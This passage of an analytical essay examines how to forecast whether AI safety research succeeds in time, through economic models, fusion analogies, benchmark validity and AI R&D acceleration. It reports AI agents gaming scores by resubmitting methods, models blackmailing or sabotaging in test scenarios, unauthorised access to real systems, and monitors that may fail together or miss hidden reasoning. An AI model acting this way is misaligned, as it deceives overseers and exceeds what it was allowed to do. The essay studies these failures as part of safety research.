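| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 15% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 87% | 0.57% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 33% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 76% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 80% | 1.20% |

All of these assumptions justify spending more than 5 percent of GDP, so the decision to spend a lot is fairly robust. The effect of the spending is much less certain. When effectiveness varies from 20 to 80 percent, the best level of spending stays between 7 and 16 percent of GDP, but the share of removable risk eliminated ranges from 15 to 87 percent. These results might be enough to set a budget, but they don't pin down how much risk the spending removes, which matters most for forecasting the chance of a catastrophe.

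Jones then ran 10 million simulations. In each, he drew the initial risk uniformly at random from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, and effectiveness from 0 to 99 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

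He presents no data to support the range for effectiveness, and he doesn't use the growth study he co-wrote, which has no data on extinction risk. In an interview with Stanford's business school, reported by Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give the exact amount to spend, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Treating every value from 0 to 99 percent as equally likely is fairly optimistic, although it looks like an admission of ignorance. It implies only about a 1 percent chance that spending a year's GDP would remove less than 1 percent of the removable risk. A forecaster as ignorant as the one in Cotton-Barratt's argument would instead spread their belief over orders of magnitude, perhaps by giving every doubling between 0.1 and 99 percent the same probability.

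The choice between these two ways of describing uncertainty about effectiveness changes the recommended spending almost fivefold. With Jones's baseline values for everything else, solving his model gives a best level of spending of about 12 percent of GDP if every value of effectiveness up to 99 percent is equally likely, and about 2.5 percent if every doubling is equally likely. Both results support his claim that countries should spend at least 1 percent of GDP.

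### Risk that falls with time

Nick Bostrom (2026) also lets risk fall gradually in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks how long developers should wait before launching AI that is far more capable than people, considering only the interests of people alive today. An AI launched too early may kill everyone, but while developers wait, people go on dying of causes that a safe superintelligence could have cured.

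Safety progress enters through one number, g, the share of the remaining risk that a year of work removes:

risk at launch after t years = p₀·(1 − g)^t

For example, if the initial risk is 50 percent and g is 10 percent, the risk is 45 percent after one year and 17 percent after ten. The formula has no term for research effort, so g has to reflect the number of researchers, the quality of their ideas and any help from AI.

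Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, which is a death rate (m₀) of 1/40 a year, and that a successful launch would reduce it to 1/1,400 (m₁). To maximise life expectancy, developers should wait until the risk falls to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the risk is already below p*, they should launch at once. The initial risk does not appear in this formula, so whenever waiting is worthwhile, the chance of catastrophe at launch depends only on g and the two death rates.

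| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if initial risk is 50% | Best wait if initial risk is 80% | Risk at launch after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

A 69 percent risk of killing everyone is acceptable in this model because success would bring a life expectancy of 1,400 years and the model doesn't count future generations. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future or are averse to risk, and in these the best wait is usually somewhat longer. In every version, the assumed rate of safety progress largely determines how dangerous the launch is.

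The values of g are scenarios rather than estimates. Bostrom chose them to cover the range of possibilities and says some may be unrealistically extreme. He advised readers not to dwell too much on the specific numbers when he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online.

His more detailed model replaces the single rate with a sequence of rates. Researchers can't study AGI before it exists, so he assumes that until then they remove 5 or 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. Once it exists, they can test it and use its abilities in their own work, so he raises the rate to 70 percent a year for about four months and then sets it at 25 percent for the following year. He then lowers it to 5 or 10 percent for five years, and to 2 percent after that, because the easier problems run out.

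The reasons for a burst of progress are plausible, but they don't determine its size. Under these assumptions, the first 1.3 years with the real system remove almost half of the remaining risk, which is as much as 6 to 13 years of earlier work would remove. Bostrom concludes that developers should often move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it. In a few scenarios with high initial risk, the best pause in the model lasts several years.

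The lengths of these pauses depend largely on the assumed schedule. Across eight scenarios and seven levels of initial risk, pausing is the model's optimal choice in 44 cases. In 32 of them the pause lasts 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, exactly the times at which the assumed rate of progress drops. If Bostrom had assumed that the fastest progress lasts for a year instead of 3.6 months, many of the shortest pauses would have been longer.

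He partly reduces the role of judgement in another version of the model, where developers don't know the initial risk and learn about it from safety tests. A system fails these tests with a probability equal to its true risk, and developers launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years after AGI becomes available and reduces the average risk from 23 to 21 percent. In another, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15 to 17 percent. Tests can correct a bad guess about the starting risk, but he still assumes values for the rate of progress and the reliability of the tests.

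Bostrom warns that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote its results without this warning, as a general argument for moving faster. Bostrom replied that he was analysing one part of a more complicated ethical question and did not endorse it as the whole answer. People could similarly quote the results of any model built on judgement without its caveats, since a figure such as 1.3 years is easier to repeat than the assumptions behind it.

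### What happens to the threshold

Jones and Bostrom need a number for the share of the risk that spending a year's GDP, or a year of work, removes. They don't need to say how much progress would count as a solution.

Jones's and Bostrom's curves are consistent with both gradual progress and a single problem that researchers either solve or don't. Suppose there is a probability f that the AI safety problem has a solution, that a solution would remove all the risk, and that each unit of effort has the same small chance of finding it. The chance of success is then f·(1 − e^(−aNx)), which is the success curve from Kortum's model multiplied by f. Multiplying the initial risk by the chance of failure gives exactly Jones's formula. Similarly, a fixed chance g each year of solving the whole problem gives the same risk as Bostrom's formula.

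This equivalence lets us compare Bostrom's rates with the record of mathematical conjectures. At Bergal's half-life of 117 years, researchers solve about 0.6 percent of open problems a year. If AI safety were one problem of that kind, launching immediately would be best under Bostrom's formula unless the initial risk were above about 79 percent. His detailed model uses rates of 5 and 10 percent, roughly 8 and 17 times the rate for conjectures. These may still be right, since AI has recently solved mathematical problems much faster than that record would suggest. But anyone who uses them assumes either that safety is much easier than a typical famous conjecture or that partial progress helps a great deal.

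The two interpretations lead to different decisions if developers can tell how much progress they have made. If risk falls gradually, they expect each year's work to make the system a little safer, and they have to decide when it is safe enough. If there is a single all-or-nothing problem, years of work may not make the system any safer until they solve it, and they should launch soon afterwards. A funder would also judge a failed project differently. A partial improvement still saves lives on average if safety is gradual, but if it is all-or-nothing, the project may have shown only that one approach doesn't work.

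Gradual models do make forecasts less sensitive to small errors. In the random-walk example with small shocks, misjudging the required improvement by a factor of two moved the chance of success from 94 percent to about 50 percent. In Jones's model, a country that spends 15.8 percent of GDP a year eliminates 67 percent of the removable risk, or 42 percent if the effectiveness parameter is halved. That is still a large change, but with a gradual model, a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of two is less likely to be completely wrong about the outcome.

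The link between effort and risk is also harder to measure than the outputs in growth studies. Heart disease kills many people every year, so medical researchers can see how far the death rate has fallen, but nobody can observe the annual fall in a risk of extinction. Forecasters can measure progress on something else, such as the sabotage-detection tool from the first section, but they then have to convert that progress into a change in risk. In that example, the best score was on course to rise by 20 points before the deadline. A forecaster who thinks every 10 points removes a tenth of the remaining risk expects 81 percent of the original risk to be left at the deadline, while one who thinks every 10 points removes half expects 25 percent.

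## Whether progress on a measured index is progress on the problem

Extending a trend to a threshold makes sense only if a problem gets closer to a solution whenever the index rises. Cook and Corlouer's success curve also depends on this assumption, since more preparedness always improves the odds. Records of conjectures don't depend on it because they count only finished solutions. The assumption is false in Kortum's search model, where a near miss doesn't improve the next idea's chances.

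Cotton-Barratt warns that one sub-question may account for nearly all the difficulty, which is a reason to doubt that progress on an index is progress on the problem. The argument for trusting an index is that gains accumulate. Researchers seldom lose an improvement once they understand it, and fixing the common failures makes the remaining ones easier to see.

### When every part has to hold

Suppose an AI system is safe only if it meets 20 requirements, such as telling the truth under pressure, ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a web page, leaving its own monitoring alone, and so on. If it meets each requirement with probability r and the failures are independent, the chance that it meets all of them is r^20. That chance is 12 percent when r is 90 percent, and 82 percent when r is 99 percent. An index that averaged the requirements would rise by only 9 points, while the chance of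 safety would rise by 70.

The table assumes that each doubling of cumulative effort halves every part's failure rate.

| Reliability of each part | All 20 hold, independent failures | All 200 hold, independent failures | All 20 hold, failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | Almost 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 12% | Almost 0% | 90% |
| 95% | 36% | Under 0.1% | 95% |
| 97.5% | 60% | 0.6% | 97.5% |
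| 98.75% | 78% | 8% | 98.75% |
| 99.4% | 88% | 29% | 99.4% |

With 20 independent parts, four doublings take the system from almost certain failure to a 78 percent chance of success. A success curve spread evenly over 20 doublings would rise only 20 percentage points over four doublings. With 200 parts, the same increase comes a little over three doublings later. A forecaster who can't tell whether there are 10 parts or 10,000 therefore doesn't know when the steep increase will come, and averaging over the possibilities makes the forecast curve much flatter.

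Parts rarely improve together, so the average can be high even when some parts lag. If 19 parts hold 99 percent of the time and the last holds 5 percent of the time, the average is 94 percent but the system holds only 4 percent of the time. If all 20 parts held 94 percent of the time, the system would hold about 30 percent of the time. Perfecting the 19 good parts would raise the chance of success only from 4 to 5 percent, which illustrates Cotton-Barratt's warning.

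The same arithmetic also supports the claim that progress makes the remaining problems easier to find. Suppose the weak part holds half the time. When the other 19 each hold 90 percent of the time, the weak part is involved in 54 percent of the system's failures. When the others each hold 99 percent of the time, it is involved in 85 percent. But researchers have to see the system fail, and survive, to learn this, so they would learn nothing about a part that fails only when an AI is powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

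Correlation between failures changes these results a great deal. If all 20 parts fail on the same occasions, the system is as reliable as any one of them, and the average is an accurate index. So when every part has to hold, correlated failures are better than independent ones.

The opposite is true of backup safeguards, where one success is enough. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail together once in a thousand cases. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three, they fail together in 5 percent of cases, and adding a fourth hardly helps. *Returning to ARC* argues that AI safety may be in this position. Even optimists about monitoring and control typically expect these methods to break down at some point, when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. The essay describes the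 breakdown as highly correlated across methods, and calls it plausible that they will all fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. An index that counted safeguards, or scored each one separately, would not measure this correlation.

### Fusion's index and its thresholds

Nuclear fusion, the subject of Cotton-Barratt's cost estimate, has both an index and known thresholds. The index is the triple product of the fuel's density, its temperature, and how long it holds its heat. Physics links these quantities to the energy a reactor releases, so researchers could calculate the thresholds long before any machine reached them. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) compiled published results from a wide range of experiments, and *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) updated them.

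The triple product of tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped machines that hold hot fuel with magnetic fields, rose for decades and then stalled. An American machine, TFTR, set a tokamak record in 1996 that still stood in the 2025 update. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have greatly overestimated progress over the next three decades.

Tokamak research continued while the index stalled. In 2021 and 2023, researchers at JET, a European tokamak in Britain, ran campaigns to sustain fusion for longer and to prepare for ITER, a larger reactor. They set records for the total energy released in one experiment, 59 and then 69 megajoules, without trying to break the triple-product record. In 1997, JET had achieved the highest energy gain of any tokamak in a run that didn't set a triple-product record.

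Experiments with the same index value can also be very different distances from success. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, reached a triple product that would roughly correspond to breakeven in a tokamak at about 230 million degrees. Its fuel was at only about 30 million degrees, so it was far from breakeven. Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither higher density nor a longer confinement time can make up for a low temperature. Wurzel and Hsu therefore advise readers to check the temperature behind any claim about the triple product.

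At the US National Ignition Facility, which uses lasers to compress a small capsule of fuel, the triple product was a good measure of progress up to ignition but not afterwards. A shot in August 2021 heated the centre of the fuel enough for the burn to start spreading. On 5 December 2022, a shot released 1.5 times as much energy as the laser delivered, which meets the US National Academies' definition of ignition. By April 2025 the ratio had reached 4.13. Yet the triple product fell in the best shots, because fuel that burns more strongly blows itself apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu stop plotting the facility's triple product after the 2021 shot and track its energy gain instead.

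Ignition is still a long way from an economic power plant. The ratio of 4.13 counts the laser energy sent to the target but not all the electricity needed to run the laser. A power plant also has to run reliably and sell electricity at a competitive price. Wurzel and Hsu call the thresholds for energy gain only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercially viable. A forecaster who set the threshold at ignition would have counted fusion as solved in 2022, but the $1,000 billion a year in Cotton-Barratt's estimate comes only from affordable fusion.

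Fusion researchers could tell when their index had stopped being useful because they could measure the energy directly. Safety researchers have no equivalent measurement of how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe.

### What safety scores track

Safety researchers score AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. An early worry was that these scores mostly reflect how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A test of truthfulness, for example, may reward a model for knowing more facts. Developers could then present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. Ren and others later addressed this problem for honesty with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs instead of whether its answers are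 correct.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) avoids the problem by comparing each model with itself before and after safety training. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and testing them on three to five benchmarks. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

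The index measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. This keeps strong results on some benchmarks from hiding a lack of progress on another, but it can't account for failures that have no benchmark.

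Their main results support the assumption that a higher score means a safer model. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Almost all the tests with Petri, a tool that probes a model's behaviour in simulated conversations, also showed gains. The Petri results improved as the benchmark scores rose.

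Less reassuringly, the same study found that gains did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark. When the agents had to find more novel methods, their benchmark scores were as good or better, but the Petri results were much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. Methods with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ considerably in how safe they make the model. The best of roughly 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck, and some agents exploited this. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a higher score.

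They also tried the approach on a frontier model. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. But the agent was optimising for that same audit, so the 65 percent is weaker evidence of safety than the small-model results, which came from methods chosen without Petri.

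### The same score from different training

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, show how much the route to a score can matter. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of fictional scenario that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different data. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

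| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More data of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

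Judged only by these scenarios, the last two datasets removed about 95 percent of the problem. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The advice data, which looked nothing like the test scenarios, produced the best overall result on a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

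Anthropic has seen the same difference in released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. A chart of blackmail rates over time would have overstated Anthropic's progress on misbehaviour in general.

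It is also unclear which kinds of training generalise. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about AIs behaving well improved alignment, and that the improvement lasted through later training. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs scored about the same on more realistic tests of conversation and independent work. The effects of the documents about misbehaviour also tended to disappear once the model learned to reason through problems. The studies used different models and documents, so both results could be right.

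In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A safety test that depends on reading a model's written reasoning may therefore catch less in newer models, so their scores could stay level while their behaviour got worse.

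### What a valid index would have to predict

A useful safety index would predict how a model behaves in situations that developers did not use to train it or to choose between training methods. The audits by Chen and Kutasov and their colleagues are a start, but they are still artificial tests. Chen and colleagues describe their evaluations as only proxies for misbehaviour in real use.

Real incidents would be a stronger check. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and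 a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both issues in its published reports on earlier tests, so those tests had identified the right weaknesses. This supports the claim that measurement exposes the problems that remain. To validate an index, though, researchers would need to show that models with better scores cause fewer incidents when they do similar work with similar safeguards.

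The index would also have to work for AI systems that don't exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if today's good behaviour is weak evidence about more capable systems. Developers could test this by trying to predict the failures of one generation of models from the scores and training of the previous one.

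Even a good record on ordinary failures might not extend to the problems that matter most. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that parts of alignment research are hard to judge, so automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had solved the problem. This is worse than a visible failure, because they would have no reason to delay a launch.

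A forecaster can include doubt about an index in the calculation. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the index tracks the problem. If it doesn't, suppose the chance of a solution within ten years is 6 percent, the historical rate for mathematical conjectures. In the random-walk example with small shocks, the index had a 94 percent chance of reaching the nearest threshold and an 8 percent chance of reaching the furthest, so the overall chances of a solution are 50 and 7 percent. Even if the index were certain to reach the threshold, the overall chance would be only 53 percent. A higher estimate would require better evidence that the index tracks the problem, or a better chance of a solution if it doesn't.

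## How the deadline changes the calculation

A safety forecaster has to ask when researchers must finish, which Bloom and colleagues did not have to do when they measured progress in chips. Most of the examples so far have used a fixed deadline of ten years. The real deadline is uncertain, and research may go faster if the deadline is early than if it is late.

### Averaging over possible deadlines

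The overall chance of success is the average of the success curve over all the possible deadlines, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(success) = Σ p(T)·F(E_T)

Here p(T) is the probability that the deadline is T years away, E_T is the cumulative effort by then, and F is the success curve.

Suppose each doubling of cumulative effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and the deadline is equally likely to be 5 or 15 years away. If cumulative effort grows 25 percent a year, it doubles 1.6 times in 5 years and 4.8 times in 15. The chance of success is 16 percent with the short deadline and 48 percent with the long one, so the average is 32 percent.

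Effort might grow faster if the deadline is near, perhaps because the AI that is about to become dangerous also helps with research, or because governments become alarmed and fund more of it. It might also grow more slowly if developers in a race move their safety researchers to other work.

| Assumption | 5-year deadline | 15-year deadline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative effort grows 25% a year | 16% | 48% | 32% |
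| It doubles every year if the deadline is short | 50% | 48% | 49% |
| Annual effort stops growing if the deadline is short | 10% | 48% | 29% |
| Growth of 25% a year, but 15 points per doubling | 24% | 72% | 48% |

Faster effort before a short deadline raises the average by about as much as a 50 percent increase in the gain per doubling. A forecaster should therefore think as carefully about how effort depends on the deadline as about the returns to effort.

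With steady growth and logarithmic returns, using the average deadline of ten years would also have given 32 percent. Using the average gives the wrong answer when success depends on reaching a threshold. In the random-walk example with small shocks, the ten-year chances were 94 percent for the nearest threshold and 8 percent for the furthest. If the deadline is instead equally likely to be 5 or 15 years away, the chances are 50 and 48 percent, because the index almost never reaches either threshold in 5 years and almost always reaches both in 15. The fourfold difference between the thresholds hardly matters when the deadline is this uncertain.

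### Researcher-years and calendar years

If cumulative effort doubles every year, researchers do half of all the work in the final year before the deadline. In the formula, this work counts as much as earlier work, but for several reasons a rush of late effort might achieve less than the same effort spread over a longer period.

Researchers often can't design the second experiment until they have seen the result of the first. If a solution requires 14 experiments in a row, and each takes six months, the work will take at least seven years. The chance of meeting a 5-year deadline is then zero, and the 49 percent average in the table falls to 24 percent.

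More researchers are also a poor substitute for faster ones. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines serial labour acceleration as AI help as useful as having the same staff work several times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Parallel acceleration is like having more staff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold serial acceleration to living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it with any amount of hiring. If progress were proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, for example, matching a tenfold serial acceleration would take a hundred times as many people.

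Even very fast researchers have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose a project takes six years, with five spent on people's work and one on experiments. If AI makes the people ten times as fast, their work takes six months but the experiments still take a year, so the project takes 18 months, a quarter of the original time.

Finally, some safety work needs AI models that don't exist yet, which is why Bostrom's detailed model includes a burst of safety progress once the real system is available.

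### Whether late effort is worth most

This last point is also an argument for concentrating effort near the deadline. Researchers with access to near-final systems can study the dangerous behaviour directly instead of guessing at it from weaker models, and they have better AI assistants. On this view, much of today's work will turn out to be about the wrong kind of system, and funders should save most of their resources for the end.

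The strength of this argument depends on how much early work stays relevant and how much of the final speed-up researchers can use. Suppose 1,000 researchers work for ten years, and AI makes each of them ten times as fast in the last year. The table shows how much of the total useful work they do in that year.

| Speed-up in the final year | All early work is relevant | A quarter of early work is relevant |
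|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 53% | 82% |
| Fourfold, because experiments take time | 31% | 64% |

The final year is worth more than any earlier one in all four cases. But in one case, the first nine years together contribute over two-thirds of the work. Early work may also determine whether the last year goes well, since people have to learn the field, build tools and decide which experiments to run first.

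In a toy model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the case for waiting is stronger when AGI is likely to be further away. Each decade, a funder chooses how much to spend and how much to invest, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. If there is an even chance of AGI by 2050, the best plan is to never spend more than about 3 percent of capital a year. If there is an even chance within a decade, the best plan is to start at 5 percent, the bottom of the range that Cook and Corlouer recommend.

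Another version of the model uses labour in place of money. Recruiting and training people earns a 20 percent return, and the field starts with about 1 percent of the labour it is likely to need. With an even chance of AGI by 2050, the best plan is to do no direct safety research before then, which means giving up on the half of cases in which AGI comes sooner. This plan is best partly because the field starts so far behind, and partly because the model assumes that funders can turn resources into research instantly at any scale. If late research is slow for the reasons above, funders should start earlier.

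### Evidence that the deadline is getting closer

If AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI, the deadline comes sooner. The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. METR's team spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's news account, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

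METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's index of many benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

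We can apply METR's range to the earlier example. Suppose the deadlines of 5 and 15 years assumed the old pace, and AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability. At twice the pace, the deadlines are 2.5 and 7.5 years away. If cumulative safety effort still grows 25 percent a year, the average chance of success falls from 32 to 16 percent. The chance is 25 percent at 1.3 times the old pace and 11 percent at 3 times. But a forecaster whose deadlines already allowed for acceleration shouldn't shorten them again.

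Safety research may speed up too. To restore the 32 percent average at twice the pace, cumulative safety effort would have to grow 56 percent a year. The same point is easier to see if we give a solution a constant chance h of arriving each year and the deadline a constant chance δ. The chance that the solution comes first is then

P = h/(h + δ)

With the 0.6 percent annual chance of a solution (h) from Bergal's conjectures and a 10 percent annual chance of the deadline (δ), the chance of solving the problem in time is about 6 percent. Doubling δ alone cuts it to about 3 percent, but doubling both h and δ leaves it unchanged. The chance therefore depends on how much safety research speeds up relative to the rest of AI research.

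METR's assessment can't settle this. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic stopped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

### Who benefits from faster research

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that computing power for experiments also matters. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas, and allowing for this reduces AI's share to below half. This is an inference from Anthropic's incentives, but if it is right, safety researchers will need more computing power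 as well as better AI assistants to keep up.

Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With computing power fixed, ten times as much labour produces only about 3.5 times as much progress. Cotra works back from a doubling of overall progress and estimates that it would take about 4 to 9 times as much labour at first, because researchers' ideas are only one source of better models and those ideas require experiments. It would take more later, because the easier ideas would run out sooner. Cotra's rough estimate for Anthropic is a tenfold acceleration of labour, close to the 12-fold acceleration its staff have informally reported.

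The same arithmetic could favour some safety research. If theoretical work needs few experiments, so that labour has an exponent of 0.9, a tenfold increase in labour would make that work almost eight times as fast. But this assumes that AI helps as much with safety theory as with improving benchmark scores.

METR also measured the effect of better AI in a small experiment (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up on a task with an obvious measure of success.

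AI did much worse when it had to invent a method by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen.

GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to achieve 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show they knew this would inflate the results. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 didn't fully match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data.

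This was one task, and developers have released stronger models since. AI has also proved famous conjectures this year, so it can do original work when a computer can check the answer. METR's findings don't conflict with Epoch AI's. METR studied people working with AI, and also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

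For safety, the inflated results may matter more than the low scores. Epoch AI's researchers caught the inflated results because they had a reliable measure and took the time to check. Safety researchers often have no such measure, so they would have to spend more time checking what AI produces. AI might then bring the deadline forward by more than it speeds up their work.

### What better forecasts of the deadline are worth

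A funder who knew the deadline could choose a better spending plan. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much this would help, using an extension of the model he developed with Corlouer. He compared two forecasts, one giving an even chance of AGI by 2027 and the other by 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast, but then became convinced of the earlier one and changed plans, would raise expected success by 40 percent. The opposite switch would raise it by 20 percent. These are relative gains, so a 40 percent gain would raise a 20 percent chance of success to 28 percent.

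The figures are approximate. Cook's model of a funder's money gives gains of 35 and 20 percent. A second model, in which a team chooses each year between building its capacity and using it for direct work, gives 45 and 18 percent. His discussion also contradicts his summary about which mistake is worse, because it describes larger gains for people who are wrongly confident in short timelines. Both models rely on the same kind of guesses as his earlier work.

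The gains are large only for a funder who was nearly certain of the wrong forecast. Moving from 40 to 60 percent confidence in the early date makes very little difference, because a plan made under that much uncertainty already allows for both dates. Cook also thought funders were spending too little even on the later forecast, so they could improve their plans by spending more without first settling which date was right.

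## Whether growth data constrain the probability at all

Even a funder who knew the exact deadline would have to guess how much work the problem requires. Economists have measured research productivity far more carefully than anyone has measured the difficulty of a safety problem, so it would help if growth data could narrow that guess. Whether the data can do this depends partly on the units in which a forecaster states the threshold.

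### Thresholds in effort and thresholds in output

Cotton-Barratt states the threshold as an amount of effort, so the chance of success depends only on beliefs about difficulty and on how much effort researchers will have put in by the deadline. The growth rate of output doesn't enter the calculation. Two forecasters who agree about difficulty and effort must give the same chance of success, even if one thinks the field's output doubles every two years and the other thinks it doubles every twenty.

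A forecaster can also state the threshold in output, such as a score on the sabotage-detection index from the earlier example. The forecaster then needs growth data to convert points into effort (10 points per doubling), but must get the required score from another source.

Suppose the deadline comes after four more doublings of effort. The middle column of the table uses the same growth curve, 10 points per doubling, for four different beliefs about the threshold. The last column keeps the thresholds at the same scores but doubles the slope to 20 points per doubling.

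| Belief about the threshold | Chance of success at 10 points per doubling | Chance of success at 20 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 20 points ahead (2 doublings at the original slope) | 100% | 100% |
| Certainly 100 points ahead (10 doublings) | 0% | 0% |
| Equally likely to be anywhere in the next 200 points (20 doublings) | 20% | 40% |
| Normal distribution centred 80 points ahead (8 doublings), with a standard deviation of 30 points (3 doublings) | 9% | 50% |

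The same growth curve is compatible with any chance of success from 0 to 100 percent. The slope does change the two uncertain forecasters' estimates, and for one of them the change is between a low chance and an even one. But this is only because they already had beliefs about the score required. If they had stated their beliefs in doublings of effort instead, both columns would be identical.

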